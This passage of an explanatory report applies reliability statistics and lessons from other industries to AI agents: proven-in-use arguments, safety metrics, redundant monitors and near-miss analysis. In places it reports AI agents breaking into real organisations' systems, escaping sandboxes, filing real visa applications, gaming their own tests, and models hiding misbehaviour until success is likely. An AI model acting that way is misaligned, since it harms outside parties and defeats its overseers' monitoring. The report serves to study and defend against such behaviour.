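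The two standards also require different amounts of failure-free operation. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that IEC 61508 uses 95% confidence, so the rule of three applies to a record with no failures. ISO 26262 uses only 70%, which reduces the multiplier from 3 to 1.2. To support a claim of less than one failure per 10 million hours, a supplier needs 30 million hours without a failure under IEC 61508 and 12 million under ISO 26262. At 70% confidence, a component that only just misses the target has a 30% chance of passing.

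The table applies these conditions to a general-purpose language model that its developer updates every two weeks. It includes Ladkin's condition that the supplier must detect every failure.

| Condition | Does the language model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Documents describe the software and its earlier use | Yes, if the developer records every version, prompt and tool |
| Earlier use covered every combination of inputs, order and timing | No, people keep writing new requests |
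| Those combinations will be equally frequent in future | No, users and attackers change what they do |
| Hardware and demand are identical | Perhaps for hardware, but not for demand |
| The supplier detects every failure | No, unsafe outputs often go unnoticed |
| The current version has enough failure-free hours | Only for modest targets |

Frequent updates limit what a developer can show about any one version. A thousand copies running day and night accumulate 336,000 hours in two weeks. By the rule of three, an incident-free record of that length can support a claimed mean time between incidents of up to 112,000 hours. To support a claim of 10 million hours, the developer would have to leave the model unchanged for nearly three and a half years or run about 90,000 copies for the same two weeks.

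A narrower product comes closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose a company uses one fixed version of a model to sort supplier invoices into ten categories. No two invoices are identical, but IEC suggests dividing possible inputs into groups, and the company could check that each type of invoice is as common as before. Clerks could also check a sample of the results. A "proven in use" argument would still be weaker for this product than for a conventional program, because the model may respond differently to two invoices that look alike to a clerk.

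### Repairs as evidence

If the strict conditions fail, some of the old record may still be useful. *Reliability growth models* treat each change as a repair and estimate how quickly repairs reduce the failure rate. In a simple version, a program starts with N faults, and each causes a failure at the same rate r. After i repairs, the failure rate is

λ = r(N − i).

If a program has 20 faults and each causes one failure per 2,000 hours, the program starts with an average of one failure per 100 hours. Fixing 10 faults raises the average time between failures to 200 hours, and fixing 15 raises it to 400. Failures in old versions are evidence about the new one because they help to show how many faults there were and how fast the failure rate was falling.

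This version assumes that every repair works and introduces no new fault. If every second repair introduces a similar fault, the average after ten repairs is only 133 hours. Pan and colleagues count retraining, new policies and tighter permission checks as repairs. A tighter check may affect only one action, but retraining can change a model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the original fault. Even a steady improvement, such as the 7% monthly fall in Cruise's disengagement rate, supports a forecast only if later changes resemble earlier ones.

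### When an update is probably no worse

A developer may have good reason to believe that an update is at least as safe as its predecessor without knowing how much safer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises several conservative Bayesian methods that use this belief to apply evidence about the old version to the updated one. The worst-case formula used earlier for driverless cars can illustrate the idea.

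Suppose an assessor has studied the old version's record and is 95% sure that it causes at most one incident per 10,000 hours. The assessor is also 90% sure that the update is no worse, however good the old version is. The assessor can then be at least 85.5% sure (0.95 × 0.90) that the update meets the same limit. To be 95% sure that the update meets a looser limit of one incident per 1,000 hours, the assessor needs about 1,300 incident-free hours from it, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who is only 50% sure that the update is no worse needs about 3,400 hours, more than the rule of three requires, so the old record doesn't help.

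The words "however good the old version is" are essential, because without them a clean old record can reduce confidence in an update. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that both versions cause one incident per 1,000 hours, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that the old version never causes an incident and the update causes one per 100 hours. If the old version now runs for 5,000 hours without an incident, confidence that the update is no worse falls from 90% to about 6%. Few assessors would hold exactly these beliefs, but they illustrate the problem. The clean record is strong evidence that the old version was very good, and a very good version is hard to match.

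### Letting safe operation earn more use

In *staged deployment*, a developer releases a system to a few users and expands access only if it operates safely. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini called "confidence bootstrapping", which uses the record so far to calculate a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will run for a limited future period without a failure. That estimate determines how far to expand access.

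Littlewood and Strigini's formula, t₀/(t₀ + t), gives a rough idea of how fast exposure can grow. If the developer wants a 90% chance of no incidents in each stage, a stage can add only a ninth of the exposure accumulated so far. Growing from 1,000 hours to a million would take 66 stages. Small stages don't make the system safer, so the chance of completing all of them without an incident is still only 0.1%, the same as if the developer had gone straight to a million hours.

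Staged releases let the developer stop before many people are harmed. Suppose a new agent causes one incident per 10,000 hours, and its developer takes a week to notice. The agent will cause about 100 incidents in that week if it runs for a million hours, but only about one if it runs for 10,000.

Staged deployment works only if early users resemble later ones, the system stays the same between stages, and any harm appears before the next expansion. If the first users are employees and the last stage is open to everyone, the early record includes hardly any attackers. A monthly review would also miss the harm from insecure code that thieves exploit eight months later.

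### One failure in two kinds of log

A detailed log also makes evidence from an old version easier to use. In an August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad calculate how much confidence an assessor can lose when a log records a failure but not its type.

In a hypothetical example, a safety monitor in a driverless car either allows a proposed manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. Before any road use, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors of either kind per 10 billion decisions. The assessor wants 95% confidence in a less strict limit, and reaches it once the monitor has made enough decisions without an error. So far, the type of log makes no difference.

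Then the monitor makes one error. If it had made about 900 billion correct decisions beforehand, the number needed to restore 95% confidence is as follows:

| What the assessor knows and believes | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| The type of error is unknown | About 10 billion |
| The type is known, and each type occurs at least once per million billion decisions | About 10 trillion |
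| The type is known, but one type may be almost impossible in a good monitor | No number is enough |

A simpler example shows why the type of error matters. Suppose a good monitor intervenes needlessly once per million decisions and misses a danger once per trillion, while a bad one makes each kind of error once per 100,000 decisions. An error of unknown type is 20 times as likely to come from the bad monitor as from the good one, but if the error is a missed danger, it is 10 million times as likely.

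Salako and Muhammad show that a worst-case method may not make up for the information missing from the less detailed log, because it finds the worst case only for the data it receives. Their remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of error types and use the lowest result. For two errors of unknown type, that means assuming in turn two needless interventions, two missed dangers, and one of each.

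These figures are worst cases calculated from illustrative targets, not measurements of a real car, and the enormous ones reflect an extremely demanding target. Detailed logs matter for other systems too, because a developer that records only "one failure" can't later work out whether a new version fixed the cause. Salako and Muhammad's example log also records the software version, road type, weather and speed, so an assessor can select the decisions that match the intended use. They apply their results only between significant updates or changes in operating environment.

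### When to restart the clock

Pan and colleagues say that evidence may expire when the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it retrieves change, and that the developer should retest whatever the change affects. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cover changes over time in their templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. A developer using these templates has to argue that a change is adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly.

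A sensible rule is to restart the count for every type of incident that a change could plausibly make more common:

| Change | What happens to the clean record |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Restart for all incidents that depend on the model's behaviour |
| New tool or wider permission | Restart for incidents that it makes possible |
| Rewritten instructions | Restart unless separate, unchanged code prevents the incident |
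| Release to a new group of users | Keep the old record for existing users and start another for the new group |
| New colours in the user interface | Keep the record after checking that nothing else changed |

Even a small repair can restart the count of failure-free hours. In Ladkin's example, the supplier fixes the logging software, leaves the part that processes temperatures unchanged and shows that the two don't interact harmfully. The new version still has to build up its own failure-free hours before it counts as proven in use. Isolating a repair in a language model is harder, because retraining adjusts numbers that the model uses for many different tasks.

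Restarting the count after an update also lets developers erase a bad record. If an agent causes four harmful incidents in 1,000 hours, its developer could release version 1.1 the next day and truthfully advertise that version 1.1 has had no incidents. The developer should therefore keep publishing the old incidents beside the new count until there is enough evidence that the update fixed their cause, even though incident-free hours should carry over only with a justification.

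A past record is hardest to apply to agents that change themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat every self-update that an agent keeps as a new version, with independent testing and human approval for important changes. They warn that a higher test score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test. An agent that rewrites its own instructions 50 times a day runs each version for about half an hour on average, which is too short to build up a useful record. Its developer could freeze the instructions, or limit safety claims to harms that a separate program prevents, provided the agent can't change that program.

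## Whether few minor incidents mean a low risk of disaster

Minor incidents are common enough to compare from year to year, but disasters are usually too rare. A developer that records 40 minor incidents one year and 20 the next has some evidence that its system is improving. To conclude that disasters have also become less likely, it has to assume that minor incidents and disasters share causes, so they rise and fall together. Anyone who uses a single incident count to measure safety makes this assumption, because minor incidents make up nearly all of the count.

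### Heinrich's ratio

The idea that fewer minor accidents mean fewer major ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many companies concluded that preventing accidents at the bottom of the triangle would reduce those at the top in proportion.

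Later data confirmed that minor injuries are much more common than serious ones. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from nearly 300 companies and found ten minor injuries for every serious one. But a ratio between totals doesn't show that minor and serious injuries have the same causes. Suppose a warehouse has 29 cut fingers and one fatal forklift crash in a year. That matches the ratio Heinrich estimated, but giving the workers gloves would prevent the cuts without making the forklift any safer.

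Heinrich's original records don't seem to have survived, so nobody can check how he arrived at his figures. His "major" injuries also included any that made a worker miss work, so the top of his triangle includes injuries far less serious than a refinery explosion.

Reported injuries and deaths in offshore drilling don't fit a fixed ratio. The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill for the US president, found that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate. The commission suspected that American companies were failing to report many injuries. If so, the true ratio might have been normal, but anyone who judged the risk of death from reported injuries would have ranked the United States as the safest of these countries.

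### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record. Shortly afterwards, an explosion during a process start-up killed 15 people and injured 180, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) recounts that BP's chief executive praised 2004 as the "best year ever" for safety at one of its refineries because so few workers were injured. That same year, audits, equipment reviews and incident investigations identified major deficiencies that the refinery failed to correct.

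Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and dropped objects, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns releases of dangerous materials or energy, which are rare but can kill many people at once. Measures that improve personal safety, such as gloves and handrails, do not stop a corroded pipe from leaking.

After the explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, with Nancy Leveson among its members. As Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel accepted that BP had greatly improved personal safety, but concluded that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

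The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several similar cases. In 1989 a series of explosions killed 23 workers at a Phillips chemical plant that had operated for several million working hours without an injury that made anyone miss work. In 2010 an explosion killed seven workers at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a few weeks after the refinery won a national safety award.

These cases show that a low injury rate doesn't rule out a disaster, but they don't show that the two are unrelated. The board investigates disasters, so its cases leave out the many plants that had few injuries and no disaster. If nine refineries in ten have good injury records, and injuries and disasters are unrelated, about nine disasters in ten will happen at refineries with good records. If only six disasters in ten happened at such refineries, a good record would be a useful sign of safety, even though most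 disasters would still follow one.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to commend the crew for having no lost-time injuries. That day the well, Macondo, blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil spilled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

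Six weeks earlier, on 8 March, the well had taken a "kick", an unwanted flow of fluid from the surrounding rock into the well. A kick can become a blowout if the crew doesn't notice it in time, and the crew responded slowly to this one. BP's rules required staff to enter such events in its incident system, but nobody did, and the manager in charge of the well team didn't know about the rule. BP studied the geology, and Transocean wrote a short report that proposed no corrective action. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither company connected the slow response with similar incidents on other Transocean rigs.

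BP's safety scorecard for the Gulf in 2009 had no line for kicks, although Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced several. It listed injury rates in detail, along with oil spills and leaks. It had headings but no figures for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks.

After the blowout, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that injury rates and deaths had been falling and that the accident was "a terrible exception to that trend". Calling it an exception makes sense only if blowouts and ordinary injuries belong to the same trend. A company could halve its minor injuries every year without making its wells any less likely to blow out.

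Transocean's bonus formula had the same flaw. It used the injury rate, the potential severity of incidents and the number of dangerous dropped objects, but no measure of well control. For 2010, when 11 people died on its rig, the formula gave executives 115% of the target payout for safety. The board committee cut this to 67.4% because of the deaths. After public criticism, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

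### Do injuries and deaths move together?

A better test would follow companies over time, whether or not they had disasters. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, using monthly records of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations over 15 years.

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. An injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work, so a cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death.

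Hallowell and colleagues fitted statistical models to each organisation's history and tested how well they predicted its later injury rate. The best model succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials, so the researchers describe the rate as 96% to 98% random. Past rates predicted later ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. Changes in the injury rate had no detectable association with deaths.

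A company that averages one recordable injury per 200,000 hours of work has a 37% chance of having none in its next 200,000 hours and a 26% chance of having two or more, even if its safety doesn't change. To establish that its rate is between 0.95 and 1.05, it would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people. Few companies are nearly that large, so a manager who gets a bonus because the rate fell from 1.2 to 1.0 has probably been rewarded for luck. This randomness doesn't make the long-run average meaningless, since a constant rate also produces unpredictable monthly counts.

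The finding about deaths is harder to assess, partly because the stated sample size can't be right. Both the paper and the peer-reviewed version that Hallowell and colleagues published in 2021 give a total of 3.26 trillion hours. Over 15 years, that would require nearly 110 million full-time workers, which is most of the American workforce. If the true figure is 3.26 billion, the ten organisations had about 109,000 workers, which is plausible. At one death per 10,000 workers a year, roughly the rate in American construction, there would have been about 160 deaths across 1,800 monthly records. Most records would have included none, and the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link between injuries and deaths. The study is a good reason not to use the injury rate as a substitute for the risk of death, but it is weaker evidence that the two have no causes in common.

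In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), safety researcher René Amalberti argued on theoretical grounds that the link between incidents and accidents weakens as systems become safer. In fairly unsafe systems, he argued, both start with a serious error or breakdown, so engineers learn how to prevent accidents by studying incidents. Once a system has fewer than about one disaster per million uses, as airlines do, most of those causes are gone. The remaining accidents tend to come from unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, none of which would cause even a serious incident alone.

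Suppose four ordinary conditions, such as a tired pilot or a slightly confusing display, are each present on 1% of flights, and a crash happens only when all four coincide. If the conditions are independent, they coincide on one flight in 100 million. With 100,000 flights a day, each condition occurs about 1,000 times a day without any harm. Nobody has much reason to report it, and more reports about tired pilots would do little to help predict the next crash.

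The 2026 break-ins suggest that most AI agents are far from this level of safety, so investigating their incidents can still reveal causes of worse ones. Amalberti's argument would matter more for a mature AI product whose developers had already fixed its obvious faults.

### Two systems

One system can have a much better incident record than another and still be more dangerous. Suppose a severity of 1 is a trivial loss and a severity of 1,000,000 is a loss a million times as bad.

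| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 a year | A 1% chance of one each year |
| Severity of each | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Average time between incidents | About 9 hours | About 100 years |
| Expected harm per year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of ten years without an incident | Practically zero | 90% |

System B's expected annual harm is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, ten times System A's, but its chance of ten years without an incident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A buyer who compared the two systems' records after a decade would almost certainly choose System B.

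If one product combined the two, the danger would be even harder to see. The product would have about 1,000 incidents a year, and the possible disaster would account for only 0.001% of the expected count but 91% of the expected harm. Halving the minor incidents would prevent 500 units of harm a year and give the developer a large drop in incidents to show customers. Reducing the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 1,000 units, but the incident record would probably look the same.

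These totals assume that a million trivial losses are as bad as one disaster. The disaster may be worse, because a company can recover from a million small refunds but not from bankruptcy. If so, there is even more reason to avoid System B.

### Counting by severity

The simplest repair is to calculate a separate rate for each severity class, as Waymo does when it reports serious injuries separately from all injuries. Expected harm is then

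s₁λ₁ + s₂λ₂ + …,

where each s is the severity of one class and each λ is its incident rate. For a class with no incidents, a cautious assessor would use the upper confidence bound. After ten clean years, the rule of three gives System B an upper bound of 0.3 disasters a year. Its record is therefore compatible with expected harm of up to 300,000 a year, 300 times System A's. Separating the classes doesn't supply the missing evidence, but it stops 1,000 trivial incidents from looking like evidence about disasters.

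A *frequency-severity curve* uses finer steps. For each severity on the horizontal axis, it gives the yearly frequency of incidents at least that bad. For the product that combines both systems, the curve starts at about 1,000 a year, drops to 0.01 just above severity 1, and stays there until severity 1,000,000. The area under the curve is the expected harm, 11,000 a year, and most of it lies in the long, low stretch above severity 1. Engineers usually plot such curves on logarithmic scales, which make that stretch visible, but the area under the curve then no longer equals the expected harm.

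Extending the left side of the curve to the right can predict how often disasters happen only if the measured slope is accurate and stays the same beyond the data. Suppose a system has 1,000 incidents a year of severity 1 or more. If the frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in severity, an incident of severity 1,000,000 or more should happen about once in 1,000 years. If the frequency falls only fivefold at each step, it should happen about once in 16 years. Data on many moderately severe incidents would help an engineer tell these slopes apart, but in the combined product the slope changes beyond the data because the disaster has a separate cause.

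The oil industry took a different approach after Texas City. On the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, the American Petroleum Institute developed a standard for measuring process safety, API RP 754. Its first edition, from 2010, sorts indicators into four tiers. The last column of the table lists suggested equivalents for a company that runs AI agents.

| Tier | In a refinery | With AI agents |
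|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with the worst consequences, such as a death or a large fire | An agent escapes its sandbox and does serious damage outside |
| 2 | A leak with milder consequences | An agent escapes but does little damage |
| 3 | A process exceeds its limits and a safety system, such as a relief valve, responds | A permission check blocks a dangerous command |
| 4 | Performance of safeguards and management, such as inspections and training | Share of planted incidents that monitors catch, overdue log reviews |

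Every tier covers the same kind of hazard, the release of dangerous material, so a sprained ankle doesn't count in any of them. Tier 1 and 2 events are rare but easier to compare between companies. Tier 3 and 4 indicators produce data much more often, but each company has to adapt them to its own equipment.

Collecting Tier 4 figures can become a formality. Transocean required crews to discuss hazards before each task and to submit a daily card about safe or unsafe behaviour. Crew members said that meetings focused on the number of cards instead of their content, and some hesitated to report colleagues for fear of getting them punished. The cards tended to record easily visible behaviour, such as not wearing safety glasses. In September 2009 Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained to senior managers that the company's supposedly forward-looking indicators were "all just different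 incident metrics" and did nothing to prevent accidents. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting completed safety reviews without checking whether the reviewers found anything.

Construction researchers are trying to measure safeguards more directly. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026) recommends identifying high-energy hazards and assessing the controls on them. For an AI agent, an engineer could list every tool that can move money, delete data or reach the internet, and test whether a separate check stops each tool from being misused. If 36 of 40 such tools have a working check, the other four deserve more attention than the agent's last hundred formatting errors.

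### When minor incidents do predict major ones

A narrower version of Heinrich's idea is much easier to defend. By the 1959 edition of his book, the 330 accidents in his ratio were "of the same kind" and involved the same person. If someone slips on the same wet step 330 times, luck may largely determine whether a slip causes a bruise or a broken hip, and drying the step would prevent both injuries.

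The kick of 8 March fits this version. It was minor, but an equally slow response to a larger kick could have led to a blowout. The Los Angeles Times reports that BP and Transocean almost entirely ignored lessons from two near misses shortly before the disaster. Kicks and the time crews take to respond to them would have been far better indicators of the risk at Macondo than the injury rate.

Some AI incidents work the same way. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once every 5,000 tasks, and one file in 1,000 is irreplaceable. If its mistakes are equally likely to affect any file, it will destroy an irreplaceable one about once every five million tasks. A developer could estimate this rate long before such a loss occurred. By contrast, a developer could learn little about how often a chatbot gives out a recipe for poison by counting its rude replies, because the two probably have different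 causes.

To check whether two kinds of AI incident share a mechanism, an investigator can start from the logs of a minor incident and ask what would have had to be different for it to become a disaster. In the case of the deleted file, only the choice of file would have had to be different. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini models earlier in 2026 also resembled the Hugging Face intrusion, since in each case a model under test entered a real organisation's systems. If the developers had found these break-ins in time, counting them separately would have given a useful warning, but a total that also included thousands of wrong refunds would have hidden them.

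An experiment gives stronger evidence. Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times in a simulated bank, and it makes 200 small payments to the wrong person and empties 20 accounts. The developer then fixes how the agent matches names to accounts, and in another 10,000 runs the small errors fall to 50. If the number of emptied accounts also falls to about five, the two kinds of error probably share a cause, because a drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it stays near 20, the fix didn't affect whatever causes the agent to empty accounts, and the lower rate of small errors is no reason to expect fewer disasters.

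Comparing past versions of the agent is easier but less reliable. Minor and severe incidents may both have become rarer simply because each version was better overall. A more informative test is whether the versions with an unusually large fall in minor incidents also had an unusually large fall in severe ones. With only five or six versions, even a strong pattern could be a coincidence.

None of these checks works well if a model behaves differently when the stakes are high. A model that misbehaves only when it has a good chance of succeeding might cause no minor incidents, so its record would look the same as the record of a model that never misbehaves.

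## How other industries support claims about rare failures

Airlines, refineries and nuclear plants also face disasters too rare for counting to give a reliable rate. Their regulators ask for a safety argument based on the design, and don't accept a clean record alone as proof. Engineers work out what would have to go wrong for a disaster to happen, estimate how likely each step is, and show that no single fault is enough to cause one. Operating experience then serves as a check on the argument.

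### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying airliners, limits the probability of each *failure condition*, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, according to how bad its effects would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
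| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

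A calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't satisfy the FAA by itself. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however rare the manufacturer thinks that failure is. If a manufacturer calculates that a bolt in the flight controls breaks once in 10 billion hours, and the aircraft would crash if it did, the design is unacceptable even though the figure meets the target.

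The rule makes sense because nobody could test a bolt for long enough to confirm such a figure. Engineers can, however, test a failure rate of once in 100,000 hours. If a design has two such bolts and they break independently, both will break in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation also assumes that somebody notices the first broken bolt before the second one breaks. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, and periodic checks can limit how long any others last. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the guidance, warned that a single fail-safe technique is seldom adequate.

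Nobody can test every state that complex software might be in, so the FAA accepts a different approach, called "development assurance". The manufacturer identifies all the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure could have worse effects. DO-178, the usual guidance for airborne software, doesn't convert the rigour of this process into a failure rate.

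For a major failure condition, a manufacturer can still cite a similar system's satisfactory service record, but it has to list the differences between the two systems and explain why the old record applies. Catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed safety analysis as well.

### Safety integrity levels

A chemical plant's emergency shutdown system may not be needed for years, so failures per hour of use are a poor measure of its reliability. The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 therefore have separate bands for functions that act at most once a year and those in frequent or continuous use.

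| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

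If pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and a SIL 2 shutdown system fails at most once in 100 demands, the tank should burst at most once in 1,000 years.

Equipment that rarely acts can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks once in 100 years on average, and engineers test it once a year. When it sticks, it stays stuck for an average of six months before a test reveals the problem, so the chance that it is stuck in an emergency is about 1 in 200. Monthly tests reduce that to about 1 in 2,400. An AI monitor can also stop working unnoticed, and a developer can test it by planting a fake incident every week.

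The standard also limits the level engineers can claim for hardware with too little redundancy, whatever their calculation shows, and recommends stricter development methods for software at higher levels.

### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers combine such figures in diagrams. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If neither starts, the operators have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and they fail one time in ten. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of a damaged core from this sequence is

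1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200 million.

A *fault tree* works backwards from one of the failures in that sequence. Each generator fails if it has no fuel, its battery is flat, or its cooling pump breaks. Drawing the tree may show that both generators take fuel from the same tank. In that case the two failures aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer.

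### When safeguards fail together

Engineers often allow for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. If each safeguard fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures have a cause that disables both, then

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million demands if their failures are independent. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, the probability that both fail on a given demand is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000.

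| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If 10% of generator failures have a common cause, the reactor's yearly risk rises from one in 200 million to about one in 2 million. A third generator that draws on the same tank would hardly reduce it. In 2011 a tsunami left only one of the 13 emergency diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant able to supply power, and three reactors melted down. Ariane 5's backup unit was similarly vulnerable because it ran the same software as the main one. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes fire, leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance.

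A developer that uses one AI model to check another should expect a fairly high β, because the same trick may fool both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US government guidance from October 2026 recommends that key facts be verified after an incident by people and by models from a different family than the one involved. That should help, although models from different companies also learn from much of the same internet.

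A person and an AI model can back each other up because they make mistakes for different reasons. People miss hazards through tiredness and habit, while a model's mistakes have other causes. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, therefore objects to judging laboratory safety assistants by their accuracy alone. Radpour calculates that a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70% would together miss 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. This figure assumes that the two miss hazards independently.

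That figure is 0.2 × 0.3, which assumes that the researcher's and the assistant's errors are independent. If the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the pair still miss 20% of hazards. Even with independent errors, the benefit disappears if the researcher starts to rely on the assistant and spots only a third of hazards unaided. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, such as when people uncritically accept wrong AI advice. But in one medical study that Radpour cites, diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% with AI support.

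AI developers can measure β, the fraction of a component's failures that its backup shares, by experiment, unlike nuclear engineers, who cannot stage thousands of floods at a power station. A developer could show 100,000 planted incidents to two monitors that each miss about 100. If the monitors fail independently, they will probably have no misses in common. If β is 10%, they will share about ten. The result applies only to incidents like the planted ones, however, and an attacker will look for something that fools both monitors.

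### Learning from accidents that nearly happened

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the open valve in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

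The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now studies such *accident precursors* systematically. Its analysts use the plant's event trees to calculate the chance that an event would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. The event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as significant if it is at least one in 1,000.

The same method could be used to weight AI near misses sensibly. Suppose an agent under test gets through two of three barriers, and the third has failed one time in 20 in tests. The event counts as 0.05 of an escape. Ten such events in a year would add up to half an expected escape, even if no escapes were recorded. An attempt blocked by the first of three strong barriers would add almost nothing.

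Near misses are useful as a warning only if someone reports them. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

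The FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes aren't protected. Pilots choose what to report, so the reports can't provide an incident rate, but they can reveal confusing charts and procedures before these cause a fatal accident.

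AI developers can share near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), but they don't have the protection pilots have when they report. The National Law Review notes that the October 2026 guidance doesn't address legal privilege, and advises companies to involve lawyers in investigations where appropriate. That advice is reasonable for a company, but pilots report freely partly because they don't need to consult a lawyer first.

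### Finding faults and closing the loop

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, engineers list how each part of a system could fail, what would follow, how anyone would notice and what would limit the damage. One of the 2026 incidents shows how this could work for an agent. Hoefer explains that Anthropic's model filed visa applications because a practice version of the form failed to load and the model found the real form instead. An analyst who had listed "practice page doesn't load" as a failure mode could have tested what the agent did next, or blocked the real website.

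Rabanser and colleagues already test agents by deliberately causing tool timeouts and error messages to see whether the agents still complete their tasks. A developer could use similar tests to look for unsafe workarounds. A list of faults to test is never complete, and the FAA warns that the usual analysis covers only the dominant ways in which parts fail.

Engineers then need a process to ensure that each failure leads to a repair. In a *corrective-action loop*, someone must record the failure, find its cause, fix it and check that the fix works before closing the case. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends a similar process. It advises developers to keep a record of the actions that controls blocked and check whether similar agents took part. Before restarting, they should confirm that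 the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

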